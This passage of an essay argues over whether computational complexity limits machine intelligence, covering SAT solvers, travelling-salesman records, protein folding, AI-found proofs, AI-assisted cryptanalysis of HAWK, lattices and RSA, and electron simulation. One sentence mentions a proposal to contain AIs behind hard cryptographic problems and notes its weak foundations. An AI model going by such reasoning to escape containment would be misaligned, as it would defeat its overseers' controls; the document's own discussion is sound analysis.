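One line of research derives powers beyond those of a Turing machine from ordinary finite machines. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2002), in *The Emergent Computational Potential of Evolving Artificial Living Systems*, model a living organism as a finite-state machine that processes an endless stream of signals. They represent learning or evolution as an infinite sequence of such machines, each handing over to the next when it enters certain states. They show that these sequences can do exactly what an interactive Turing machine can do with advice, which here depends on how long the machine has run.

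The extra power comes from the advice, just as advice lets P/poly include some undecidable problems. No algorithm has to generate the sequence of machines, so the nth machine can contain a bit recording whether the nth program ever stops. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen accept that no such system will solve an undecidable problem without the right inputs from outside.

An infinite sequence of this kind can therefore be a hypercomputer by definition. But no machine in it is one, only finitely many have run at any given time, and the model includes no physical process to supply the advice. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen suggest that the members of human society jointly play the role of advice, because society develops unpredictably. But unpredictability is not enough, since an endless series of coin flips is almost certainly uncomputable too, yet doesn't help anyone decide which programs stop. They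 also accept that a growing coral colony has in principle the same computational potential as human society, though it would have to grow exponentially to keep up. A measure that ranks corals and people together has little to do with intelligence as most people understand it.

The finite-machine reply needs only one machine from such a sequence, as long as that machine is large enough for the inputs that arise. A correct halting table exists for each size, but anyone who concludes from this that one machine could solve the halting problem at every size is assuming hypercomputation and is no longer making that reply.

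Wiedermann (2012), in *A computability argument against superintelligence*, uses models like these to argue for a limit on machine intelligence. The paper places human-level intelligence within a class called Σ₂, which contains problems even harder than the halting problem, such as deciding whether a given program stops on only finitely many inputs. The computation needed for some problems in Σ₂ grows faster than any computable function, so Wiedermann concludes that even exponential growth in computing power cannot produce superintelligence.

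This conclusion does not follow from an upper bound on human intelligence. People may fall far short of the bound, and there is no evidence that anyone can decide the halting problem for every program, let alone solve harder problems. If people solve only computable problems, a machine can surpass them by solving the same problems faster and more accurately. Chess programs already beat every human player using only ordinary computation.

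### If exotic physics is unavailable

Aaronson suggests that the hardness of NP-complete problems may one day have the same status as the second law of thermodynamics or the impossibility of faster-than-light signals: a basic fact that no physical process solves these problems in polynomial time. If so, no physical machine could avoid the bounding argument for NP-complete problems, though quantum computers would keep their advantage in factoring and in simulating nature.

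The finite-machine reply would still hold, because this principle, like P ≠ NP, sets no minimum time for inputs of a particular size. The physics that counts against hypercomputers also supports the reply's premise that real computers have finite memory, since it suggests that every region of space can hold only a finite amount of information. But the same physics limits how large a computer can be.

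## Hard problems in their easier forms

The first premise of the bounding argument is that most tasks an intelligent agent needs to solve belong to hard complexity classes. The theorems behind this premise apply to algorithms that solve every instance exactly, including the worst ones. Few practical tasks require this. A delivery firm, for example, needs only a good route through today's stops. *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists several ways to relax these requirements, each of which can make a hard problem much easier.

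### Typical inputs and special cases

One way to make a problem easier is to accept an algorithm that is fast on typical inputs but slow on a few. Quicksort sorts a list by picking one item, separating the smaller items from the larger ones, and repeating this on each part. On a million items in random order, it makes about 28 million comparisons. If it always picks the first item and the list is already sorted, it makes about 500 billion. Programmers often prefer it to methods with a better worst case because it is usually faster. But an attacker who can choose the list can force the slow case and overload a server.

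The simplex method, which solves linear programs such as finding the cheapest mix of animal feeds that supplies enough of each nutrient, has an even worse worst case. The possible mixes form a many-sided solid, and the method moves along its edges from corner to corner until it reaches the best one. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, describes OpenAI's solution to one of the two big open problems in optimization, released in November 2026. It shows that on some solids, even the shortest path between two corners has more edges than any polynomial allows, so no rule for choosing the next corner can make the simplex method fast in every case. Engineers have still relied on it since the 1940s because it is fast on the problems they need to solve.

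Another way is to use some special feature of the inputs. If every bracket in a satisfiability formula has at most two variables, the problem is in P. The bracket "(x or y)" means that if x is false, y must be true, so an algorithm can follow chains of these implications. The formula has no solution exactly when the chains show that some variable must be false if it is true, and true if it is false.

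A special feature can even get around a proved lower bound. A list of n items has n! possible orders, and each comparison of two items at best halves the number that remain. Any method that sorts only by comparing items therefore needs about n log n comparisons. But a teacher sorting exam papers marked from 0 to 100 can put each paper on one of 101 piles, one for each mark, which takes n steps. The lower bound does not apply here because the teacher reads the marks directly instead of comparing papers.

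### How a SAT solver learns from failed guesses

Programs called SAT solvers handle planning problems with millions of variables and brackets, although satisfiability is NP-complete. Most of the leading ones use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced in 1996. "Clause" is the technical name for a bracket. Suppose that a long formula includes these three:

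1. (not z or w)
2. (not x or not w or v)
3. (not w or not v)

The solver guesses that x, y and z are true, in that order. Bracket 1 now forces w to be true. Since x and w are both true, bracket 2 forces v to be true. But bracket 3 does not allow w and v to be true together, so the guesses lead to a contradiction.

A simple search would just change its latest guess. Later, after changing y to false, it would try z as true again and reach the same contradiction. A CDCL solver first finds the cause of the contradiction. If x and w are true, v must be true to satisfy bracket 2 and false to satisfy bracket 3, so x and w can never be true together. The solver adds this fact to the formula as a new bracket, (not x or not w).

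The guess about y did not contribute to the failure, so the solver drops it and returns to the point where it had guessed only x. The new bracket then makes w false, and bracket 1 makes z false. The new bracket also prevents the solver from repeating the failure. If the solver had guessed 20 unrelated variables between x and z, a simple search could have repeated the failure about a million times, once for each combination of their values.

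Nobody fully understands why this works so well on industrial formulas, and it doesn't work on every formula. The solver derives each new bracket by combining earlier ones, as it combined brackets 2 and 3 above. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that any proof of Aaronson's puzzle about pigeons and holes must be exponentially long if it uses only such steps, which is why the satisfiability programs of 2011 did so badly on it.

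### Tours of 85,900 cities and more

Bellman's method for the travelling salesman problem would need about 10²⁵⁸⁶⁸ steps for 85,900 cities. In 2006, researchers nevertheless used a program called Concorde to find the shortest tour through 85,900 points on a computer chip and prove it was the shortest.

University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* explains how such a proof works. Concorde begins with an easier problem, a linear program that gives each link between two cities a value from 0 to 1. A real tour gives the links it uses a value of 1 and all others 0. The program also allows fractions, so its best solution can't be longer than the shortest tour and may be shorter, which makes it a lower bound on the length of any tour.

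Concorde then adds rules that every tour obeys, to bring this bound closer to the length of the shortest tour. One rule is that the values of the links at each city must add up to two. If six cities lie in two distant groups of three, that rule alone would allow two separate triangles, which do not form a tour. A second rule excludes them by requiring the links between any group of cities and the rest to add up to at least two. When further rules stop helping, Concorde picks a link and splits the problem into tours that use it and tours that don't. It can discard either part if that part's lower bound exceeds the length of a tour it already has.

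The same page describes a 2025 record, the shortest tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea, which is the largest problem of this kind that anyone has solved using a road map. Within an hour of receiving the data, Keld Helsgaun had a tour that turned out to be less than 0.1% too long, which would have been good enough for a delivery firm. By the next day he had found a tour of the shortest possible length. Proving that no shorter tour exists took about two more months, and the whole project used roughly 44 years of processor time.

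For larger problems, researchers settle for a tour that they can prove is close to the shortest. *Complexity no Bar to AI* cites a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the optimum by 2007. The figure is right, but the date seems too early. According to the University of Waterloo's *World TSP*, the lower bound dates from 2007, but the tour dates from October 2011. Yuichi Nagata set the current record in October 2025 with a tour of about 7.5 million kilometres, 44 metres shorter than the previous best. It is at most 0.0471% longer than the optimum. That percentage is measured against the lower bound, which nobody has improved since 2007, so the tour may be closer to the optimum or even optimal.

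Other large tours run through maps of stars. The University of Waterloo's *3D Star TSPs* lists a tour of 119,614 stars that is provably the shortest possible, one of 2,079,471 stars within 0.00074% of the shortest length, and one of 1.33 billion stars within 0.38%.

None of this contradicts the theorems, because hard instances still exist. *TSP instances that require exponentially many subtour elimination constraints* (Vercesi and Buchanan, 2026) constructs maps on which Concorde's running time grows exponentially. On these maps, the linear program's best whole-number solution is a set of separate loops shorter than any tour, unless the program includes exponentially many of the rules that exclude such loops. But Vercesi and Buchanan designed the maps to be difficult, whereas real roads are not laid out to make routing hard.

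### Randomness and changing the problem

Randomness can protect an algorithm from its worst case. If quicksort picks its pivots at random, no list reliably makes it slow, even one chosen by an attacker. Some randomised algorithms are always fast but occasionally wrong, though repeating them can make the chance of error very small. The Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers mistakes a composite number for a prime at most a quarter of the time. After 50 independent rounds, the chance that it has made this mistake every time is less than 1 in 10³⁰, far below the chance of a hardware fault.

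Randomness probably doesn't make NP-complete problems easy. Most theorists believe that ordinary algorithms can solve in polynomial time any problem that randomised algorithms can. One of OpenAI's results from October 2026 proves the corresponding statement for algorithms with very little memory.

People can also change the problem. If a warehouse robot is worse than a person at finding its way, the owner can put barcodes on the floor instead of improving the robot's vision. A university that can't fit its exams into the available slots can set a second version of one exam for the students with a clash. Some problems can't be changed this way, such as simulating a molecule, because the laws of chemistry are fixed.

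### Protein folding

Ramez Naam, one of the critics Branwen answers, gave protein folding as an example of a problem that can be exponentially difficult. A protein is a chain of amino acids, often hundreds of them, that folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Theorists had studied a simplified model in which the chain runs along the lines of a grid and some of its amino acids repel water. The best fold puts as many of the water-repelling ones as possible next to each other. In 1998, Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the best fold on a cubic grid is NP-hard.

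That theorem covers every possible chain, but living things use only a tiny fraction of them. Evolution has favoured chains that fold reliably, and many of these fold in less than a second. If no physical process can solve NP-hard problems quickly, as Aaronson suggests, this speed is evidence that natural proteins are not the hard instances.

AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicted the shapes of natural proteins in a blind test in 2020. Its typical error for the protein's backbone was about one ångström, roughly the width of an atom. The network learned from about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had measured, and it compares each protein with its relatives in other species instead of searching for the fold with the lowest energy. Two amino acids that tend to change together during evolution are probably close together in the folded protein. DeepMind has since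 released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

AlphaFold 2 does not solve the grid problem, and its predictions come with no guarantee. It is less reliable for proteins that have few known relatives, several shapes or no fixed shape. It also does not show the steps by which a chain folds. It depended on decades of laboratory measurements, so the same approach would not work on a problem without such data. The hardness theorem still holds, but it concerns a different problem from the one biologists needed to solve.

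### Mathematics as a human refuge

Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, who wrote that theorists had proved some mathematical problems to be so complicated that they would always be difficult or impossible for computers. Myhrvold concluded that, at least for now, people who extend "the boundary of computationally hard problems need never fear for lack of work". Branwen replied that chess and Go, Myhrvold's own examples of AI success, are hard in the same sense.

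Myhrvold is right that some mathematical problems are impossible for computers. No algorithm can tell, for every statement, whether it has a proof, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. But deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols is an NP problem if the input is counted as at least n symbols long, because a computer can check a proposed proof quickly. It is also NP-complete. Kurt Gödel raised this question in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, and thought that a machine able to answer it in about n or n² steps could replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions.

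No one has found such a method, and trying every possible proof is hopeless because an alphabet of 60 symbols allows about 10¹⁷⁷⁸² strings of 10,000 symbols. AI systems nevertheless found many major proofs in 2026. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents solutions to ten problems on which the main result had not improved for at least a decade. OpenAI's model solved 372 problems for the October release with far less computing power than one might expect. The average result used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

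The model didn't need a fast method for finding every short proof. Mathematicians choose their conjectures for a reason, and a proof can usually build on earlier theorems and methods, so finding one doesn't require guessing strings of symbols.

Checking a proof is easier than finding one, but it still takes work. The Xena blog's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains what it means for a proof to pass Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. About 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with Lean code, and three of the papers without it have since been withdrawn because of a sign error. For around 38 results, the statement in the code is only related to the paper's main theorem, so a person has to read what the computer has checked. Long proofs can also be hard to run. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the blog's author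 could check it only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* argues that AI's best results are hard to judge without a "denominator", the number of problems tried. In October, Lance Fortnow noted on Computational Complexity that OpenAI's model had solved under 10% of the problems given to it. If the 372 problems it solved are less than a tenth of the total, it tried more than 3,700. In June, Fortnow had written on the same blog that for every AI proof there were hundreds of problems on which AI had made no progress.

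These failures are consistent with the bounding argument, since the remaining problems may be much harder than the ones the model solved. But they don't show that NP-hardness stopped the model. Some of the statements may have no short proof, and others may need only an idea that the model didn't have. Human mathematicians had not solved any of them either, so the success rate is little evidence of whether machines or people are better at mathematics. People still have unsolved problems to work on, as Myhrvold expected, but they can no longer assume that such problems are beyond machines, which can solve hundreds of them.

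### Fortnow's Optiland

If P = NP with a practical algorithm, a computer could quickly find a formal proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 4 November 2026), Fortnow recalls an old joke that anyone who proved P = NP would win all seven $1 million Millennium Prizes, by using the result to solve the other six problems.

Fortnow uses the name "Optiland" for a world that has the benefits of P = NP but keeps its secret codes secure. In 2022 Fortnow argued that machine learning and better optimisation were already moving us toward it. A program that could fill in the details of Fortnow's own informal proofs still seemed far off, but less than five years later, AI was finding the proofs itself. Fortnow now thinks we are running out of practical problems that still require P = NP, and asks what P = NP would make possible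 today, apart from breaking codes.

OpenAI's model found proofs for fewer than one in ten of the problems it attempted. A practical algorithm for NP-complete problems would find a proof for every one of those problems that has a short enough proof, and would establish that the others have none that short. It would also replace the months of computation it took to prove the Korean tour optimal. Fortnow is probably right that most people would notice little difference in their daily lives, but the algorithm would make a large difference to mathematics.

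Fortnow still believes that settling P versus NP will take new techniques that AI won't find on its own, though he has given up predicting what AI will prove next. The VP versus VNP conjecture, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, may already have been proved. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported two proofs of it on 3 December, but proving it does not settle P versus NP.

### Limits on approximation

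One of the proofs in OpenAI's October release strengthens the bounding argument by settling the unique games conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes the conjecture roughly as the claim that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even when a poor approximation is acceptable.

In one kind of unique game, each variable is a whole number from 0 to 99. Each constraint fixes the difference between two variables, for example that y is 7 more than x, with 0 following 99. Once x has a value, only one value of y satisfies the constraint, which is why the game is called unique. If all the constraints can be satisfied at once, a solution is easy to find by trying each of the 100 values for one variable and working out the rest from the constraints. But if even 1% of the constraints must fail, this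 method can fail badly, because a single bad constraint makes every value worked out from it wrong.

Khot conjectured that for every ε > 0, if the variables have enough possible values, it is NP-hard to distinguish two kinds of game. In the first, some assignment satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints, and in the second, no assignment satisfies more than a fraction ε. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) summarises the proof, which translates any 3-SAT formula into a game in polynomial time. Satisfiable formulas become games of the first kind, and unsatisfiable formulas become games of the second. The result also has a Lean proof.

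Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the theorem implies that, for a whole series of optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than semidefinite programming, one of the main tools for approximation. One example is Max-Cut, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. In the 1990s, Michel Goemans and David Williamson found an algorithm that represents the points as arrows in a high-dimensional space, makes linked arrows point as far apart as it can, and then cuts the space in two at random. On average, the number of links between the resulting groups is at least 87.8% of the maximum possible. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage.

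Vertex Cover is the problem of finding the smallest set of points that touches every link, such as the fewest junctions where cameras could watch every street. A simple algorithm finds a street with no camera, puts one at each end, and repeats. Any solution needs a camera at one of those two junctions, so the algorithm never uses more than twice the minimum. OpenAI's model proved that guaranteeing any fixed factor below two is NP-hard.

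Fei, Minzer and Wang (2026), in *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness*, proved a related conjecture without using AI for the mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine, they hurried to publish it after hearing rumours of OpenAI's proof. Suppose a university's exams can fit into three slots with no clashes. Their result implies that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to find a clash-free timetable with 1,000 slots, or any other fixed number, for every such university. In mathematical terms, the exams are the points of a network, the clashes are its links, and the slots are colours that linked points can't share.

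| Problem | Best known polynomial-time guarantee | Known to be NP-hard before these results | Known to be NP-hard now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max-Cut | 87.8% of the best cut | More than 94.1% | More than 87.8% |
| Vertex Cover | 2 times the minimum | Less than 1.41 times | Less than 2 times |
| Colouring a 3-colourable network of n points | Slightly fewer than n^0.2 colours | 5 colours | Any fixed number of colours |

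These theorems give Walsh's claim that heuristics have limits much better support than it had in 2016. If P ≠ NP, known algorithms for Max-Cut and Vertex Cover already give the best guarantee that any polynomial-time algorithm can, so greater intelligence would not improve it.

But like Håstad's result on 3-SAT, these theorems concern only the worst case. Fei and colleagues also consider letting the number of allowed colours grow with the network. Under a somewhat stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, their method rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if that number grows as slowly as a logarithm taken repeatedly, perhaps ten times over. Five successive base-2 logarithms already reduce the number of atoms in the observable universe to below 1, so this version places no useful limit on networks of realistic size.

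The limits also vary greatly from one NP-hard problem to another. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard even on a flat map, but Sanjeev Arora showed in 1996 that a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a tour on such a map within 1% of the shortest, or within any other fixed percentage. If the distances can be arbitrary numbers, so that a detour may be shorter than the direct route, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a tour within a fixed percentage of the shortest, however large, unless P = NP.

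### Complexity class as evidence of difficulty

A problem's complexity class gives some evidence of how hard the problem is in practice. The pseudonymous writer Noosphere89, summarising Branwen's argument, originally claimed that knowing a problem's class is approximately no evidence for any conclusion people draw from it. One reader objected that learning that sorting takes about n log n steps is good evidence that sorting is easy, even though the general pattern has exceptions. Noosphere89 then withdrew the claim and defended a weaker one, that a problem's class is some evidence but usually not enough to show that an AI can't solve it.

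The weaker claim is more plausible. Someone who knows only that a problem is NP-hard should expect it to be harder than a problem in P, and should not count on an exact method that always works. The same reader suggested that the average-case complexity of finding an approximate answer is a better guide than the worst-case complexity of finding an exact one. That is right in principle, but theorists know far less about average cases, so the worst-case class is often the only result available.

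A problem's complexity class matters most when people have little experience with the problem. Once they have tried good algorithms on the instances they need to solve, the results are much better evidence. A delivery firm can learn more about its prospects from the record tours than from the travelling salesman problem's NP-hardness. Before 2020, biologists had no successful method for predicting how proteins fold, so they had some reason to take the hardness of the problem seriously. But real proteins fold quickly, which was already a reason to doubt that the hardness result applied to them.

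## Problems that stay hard for any machine

Cryptographers look for problems on which none of these shortcuts work. If they have found some, no machine can solve those problems, however intelligent it is. Some physicists think the same is true of calculating exactly how electrons behave. A different kind of limit applies to forecasting chaotic systems such as the weather. Limits like these would cap intelligence in general only if an agent needed to solve these particular problems to get most of what it wanted.

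### One-way functions

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying the primes 61 and 53 to get 3,233 takes a moment, but someone who starts with 3,233 has to search for the two primes. With primes hundreds of digits long, multiplying is still quick, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a reasonable time.

Formally, a function f is one-way if a polynomial-time algorithm computes it and, for every randomised polynomial-time algorithm A and every number k,

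Pr[f(A(f(x))) = f(x)] < 1/nᵏ

once n, the length of x, is large enough. The probability is taken over a random x and A's own random choices. An algorithm that reversed f on just one input in a million, at every length, would show that f is not one-way. NP-hardness is a much weaker property, because an NP-hard problem can be easy on nearly all inputs.

This definition removes most of the shortcuts that help with routes and timetables. Typical inputs are hard, people pick their keys at random, and designers avoid keys with known weaknesses. A nearly correct answer is useless, since decrypting a message with one wrong digit in the key produces gibberish. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, which is too many to guess. The one shortcut left is to change the problem, for example by stealing the key.

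Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, but P ≠ NP is not known to imply that one-way functions exist. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described several worlds that might be ours. In one, Heuristica, P ≠ NP but NP problems are easy on typical inputs, so secret codes are impossible. In another, Minicrypt, one-way functions exist but public-key cryptography does not. Public-key systems, which let strangers communicate securely, also need a "trapdoor", a secret that lets whoever holds it reverse the function easily. According to *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, people have found only a handful of suitable problems, and too few researchers have studied them to be certain that no good attacks remain. Adams's proposal to contain AIs with hard problems, as cryptographers contain attackers, therefore relies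 on conjectures stronger than P ≠ NP.

Theorists have proved that some computations are hard for any machine of a certain kind, but the proofs are usually little help at realistic sizes. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved the VP ≠ VNP conjecture, as Aaronson (2026) describes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The conjecture concerns the permanent, a number calculated from an n-by-n grid by taking every way of choosing one entry from each row and column, multiplying the entries in each choice, and adding up the products. The proofs show that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to compute it. Anthropic's lower bound grows like e to the power c(log n)^(4/3), for some constant c. If c is 1, the bound for a 100-by-100 grid is about 2,100 operations, fewer than the grid's 10,000 entries. The best known method needs roughly 2¹⁰⁰ operations.

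### HAWK and the lattice attacks

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets the holder of a secret key prove that a message is theirs. It was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. To break it, an attacker has to find the rotation that turns one lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, into another.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK in 60 hours, for about $100,000. Mythos found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Mathematicians had already proved that this symmetry would help an attacker, but they didn't know whether anyone could find it efficiently. For HAWK-256, a small version its designers had offered as a challenge, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a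 factor of 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the attack took 3 hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores.

The attack still takes exponential time, and the larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to break. Because the attack roughly halves the exponent, designers could restore the old security by doubling the key length. But longer keys would make HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was its main attraction, so it will very likely not become a standard, according to *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results*. According to the same post, the attack used no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough application of known tools. That was enough to show that experts had overestimated how hard HAWK was to break.

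A discovery can't change a problem's complexity class, only what people know about the class or how much computation they think the problem requires at a given size. The attack on HAWK changed the estimate of the computation required but revealed nothing about the problem's class. Another of Anthropic's results changed what theorists know about a problem's class without changing that kind of estimate.

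That result concerns module lattices, the basis of several post-quantum standards already in use. Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that solves some module-lattice problems in n^O(log n) steps, far fewer than exponential, where n is the size of each repeating block in the lattice. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded that theorists could no longer consider these problems hard for quantum computers, though the algorithm appeared to be impractical. At n = 256, the size in the standards, n^(log₂ n) is only 2⁶⁴, but the hidden constants are enormous. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, estimates that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the weakest version of the standards, vastly more than older attacks need. The standards also gain strength by adding blocks of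 the same size, so the algorithm's growth rate in n doesn't describe how their security increases. The panel advised people to keep adopting the standards.

Some ciphers have fixed key sizes, so the time needed to break them has no growth rate. AES, which encrypts most internet traffic, has three key sizes. Trying every 128-bit key counts as constant time in complexity theory, but it would take about 10²² years at a billion keys a second. Mythos sped up the best attack on a weakened version of AES, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten, by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack still requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker.

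### The factoring records

RSA, one of the most widely used public-key systems, depends on the difficulty of factoring the product of two large primes. In 1991 the company behind it published a list of such numbers as a challenge. In 2020 a team factored one of them, the 829-bit RSA-250, using 2,700 years of processor-core time, according to UC San Diego's *New record set for cryptographic challenge*.

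In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, broke this record by factoring the 862-bit RSA-260. Lu attributed the result to "good old paper and pencil". Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* called this a probable joke and guessed that Lu had tested primes at random. Random testing can't explain the result, because there are about 3 × 10¹²⁷ primes of the relevant length. kjfriedo's later report, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, credits graphics chips (GPUs) and AI agents.

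Sixteen days later Stephen Weis, an Anthropic researcher, factored an 896-bit number with Claude's help and published the two primes in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). Anyone can check them with one multiplication. Claude had adapted existing factoring software to run on GPUs, and the factoring took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026).

These records did not depend on a better algorithm. The best published method, the number field sieve, factors a number N in roughly

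exp(1.92 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3))

steps. This grows more slowly than an exponential in the number of digits, so RSA keys have to be long. An 862-bit key is about as strong as a 74-bit key for an ordinary cipher, by the reckoning of *New RSA number factored*. The formula makes the 2,048-bit keys in common use about 3.5 × 10¹⁰ times harder to break than the 896-bit record, a figure that the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) also gives. At the same efficiency, that would take a trillion GPU-years.

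That estimate assumes that the best published method is the best method, which is now doubtful. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that tests of their unreleased models had revealed flaws in some of the codes that people rely on online. The flaws have always been in the mathematics itself, not in how programmers applied it. They don't affect the post-quantum standards. The companies are keeping the methods secret and haven't named the affected systems. But in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Tsai (2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves needs replacing. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) reported that officials said there was no immediate threat.

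The argument that cryptography is a permanent barrier to AI is therefore stronger for some codes than for others. I would not bet on any particular public-key system lasting, but I would be surprised if AI broke every cipher, because designers can use AI too and longer keys are practical. Even a perfect cipher would not show that machine intelligence has a low limit. It would stop every attacker, however intelligent, so it can't show how much attackers differ in ability at other tasks.

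### Simulating electrons

Physics supplies hard problems that nobody designed. One computational physicist, in an online essay about the limits of superintelligence, uses the band gap, which is the range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have. It determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs. In principle one can calculate it from the Schrödinger equation,

H|Ψ⟩ = E|Ψ⟩,

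where Ψ, the wave function, assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons together. If we divide space into K points in each direction, N electrons have K^(3N) arrangements. The smallest repeating unit of table salt has 28 electrons, so with K = 10 the wave function consists of 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. For titanium dioxide, with 76 electrons, it is 10²²⁸.

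Physicists therefore use approximations such as density functional theory, which replaces the wave function with the density of electrons at each point in space. The density takes only K³ numbers to describe, but the theory includes a term for the interactions between electrons that nobody knows exactly. The simplest version, LDA, treats the electrons as if they formed a uniform gas, and its computing time grows as N³. A more accurate method called GW grows as N⁴. For illustration, the physicist ignores differences in the constant factors and assumes that LDA takes one minute for 100 electrons on a 128-core machine.

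| Electrons | LDA | GW |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

LDA often gets band gaps wrong by a factor of two or more. Even the full GW method was off by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide, so no current method can guarantee 1% accuracy for every material. The physicist argues that greater intelligence may not help, because mathematics limits how accurate an answer can be in a given time. If so, a superintelligence would struggle to use calculation alone to design nanomachines that worked the first time. The essay concludes that if one step of such a plan is "incomputable", the whole plan is too.

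*10 quick takes about AGI* calls this last claim misleading, because results about general methods don't show that a particular case is infeasible. That objection is sound. "Incomputable" is also the wrong word, because a computer with enough time could solve the equation to any desired accuracy. And K^(3N) is the amount of computation needed to write out the whole wave function, which is only one of many methods, so it isn't a lower bound on the computation needed to solve the equation.

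The table still gives a reason not to dismiss hardness too quickly, because GW is infeasible for 10,000 electrons even though both methods run in polynomial time. A theorem also supports the physicist's pessimism. In 2009 Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved that an efficient way to compute the unknown term exactly for every system would also give an efficient way to solve every problem in QMA, a quantum counterpart of NP. But their proof uses electrons in specially arranged magnetic fields, a condition not found in silicon or diamond.

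### The exchange over AlphaFold

One reader replied that AlphaFold had already refuted the essay, since protein folding also involves extremely complicated equations and AlphaFold easily beat the poor approximations that existed before it. The physicist answered that this showed only that the limit for proteins was higher than people had thought. The physicist added that problems in different fields need not be equally hard, and that AlphaFold's accuracy was closer to 90% than 99.9%. The physicist also suspected that the older rules for folding were partly guesswork and so easier to beat, whereas physicists know the exact equation for electrons.

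Another reader thought the band gap was more of a quantum problem than protein folding, since researchers often model proteins with classical physics, treating each bond as a spring. AlphaFold was also trained on evolved proteins, so it might do worse on artificial ones.

AlphaFold shows that a machine can predict the result of a process without simulating it, so the size of the wave function alone doesn't establish a limit on AI. It doesn't show that the same approach will work for band gaps. Networks in this field are often trained on the output of density functional theory, and those networks reproduce its errors, so they save time without improving accuracy. Approximations better than GW may exist, but nobody knows how much better they can get. Quantum computers might eventually simulate some materials directly.

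The strongest reply was that a machine doesn't need perfect solutions to outperform people or existing methods. Magnus Carlsen doesn't play mathematically perfect chess, but an ordinary player should still expect to lose to him. A machine that predicted band gaps to within 3% would fail the physicist's test but still be better than every existing method.

### Errors that double

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. One example is the process of repeatedly doubling a number between 0 and 1 and dropping the whole-number part. Starting from 0.3, the sequence runs 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2, 0.4. Starting from 0.301, it runs 0.602, 0.204, 0.408, 0.816, 0.632, 0.264, 0.528. The gap grows from 0.001 to 0.128 in seven steps, and two steps later a forecast based on the slightly wrong starting number is useless.

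Suppose errors in a temperature forecast double every two days, and the forecast is worthless once the error exceeds 3.2 °C. An initial error of e₀ grows to e₀ · 2^(t/2) after t days. The table gives the largest initial error that still allows a useful forecast.

| Length of forecast | Largest initial error |
| --- | --- |
| 10 days | 0.1 °C |
| 20 days | 0.003 °C |
| 30 days | 0.0001 °C |
| 100 days | 0.000000000000003 °C |

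Each additional two days of forecast requires measurements twice as precise. An agent whose instruments are a thousand times more precise than its rival's can therefore forecast only about 20 days further ahead. Similarly, if a search over n variables takes 2ⁿ steps, a thousand times more computing power adds only about ten variables.

But computing power is not what the forecaster lacks. Doubling a number is about the easiest calculation there is, and in binary it only shifts the digits one place to the left. Forecasting 50 steps ahead takes 50 shifts and 50 correct digits of the starting number. If the forecaster has measured only ten, no calculation can supply the rest, even on a machine with unlimited speed and memory. Complexity classes don't come into it. (Real weather models also need more computing power to use finer measurements, so the two limits are harder to separate there.)

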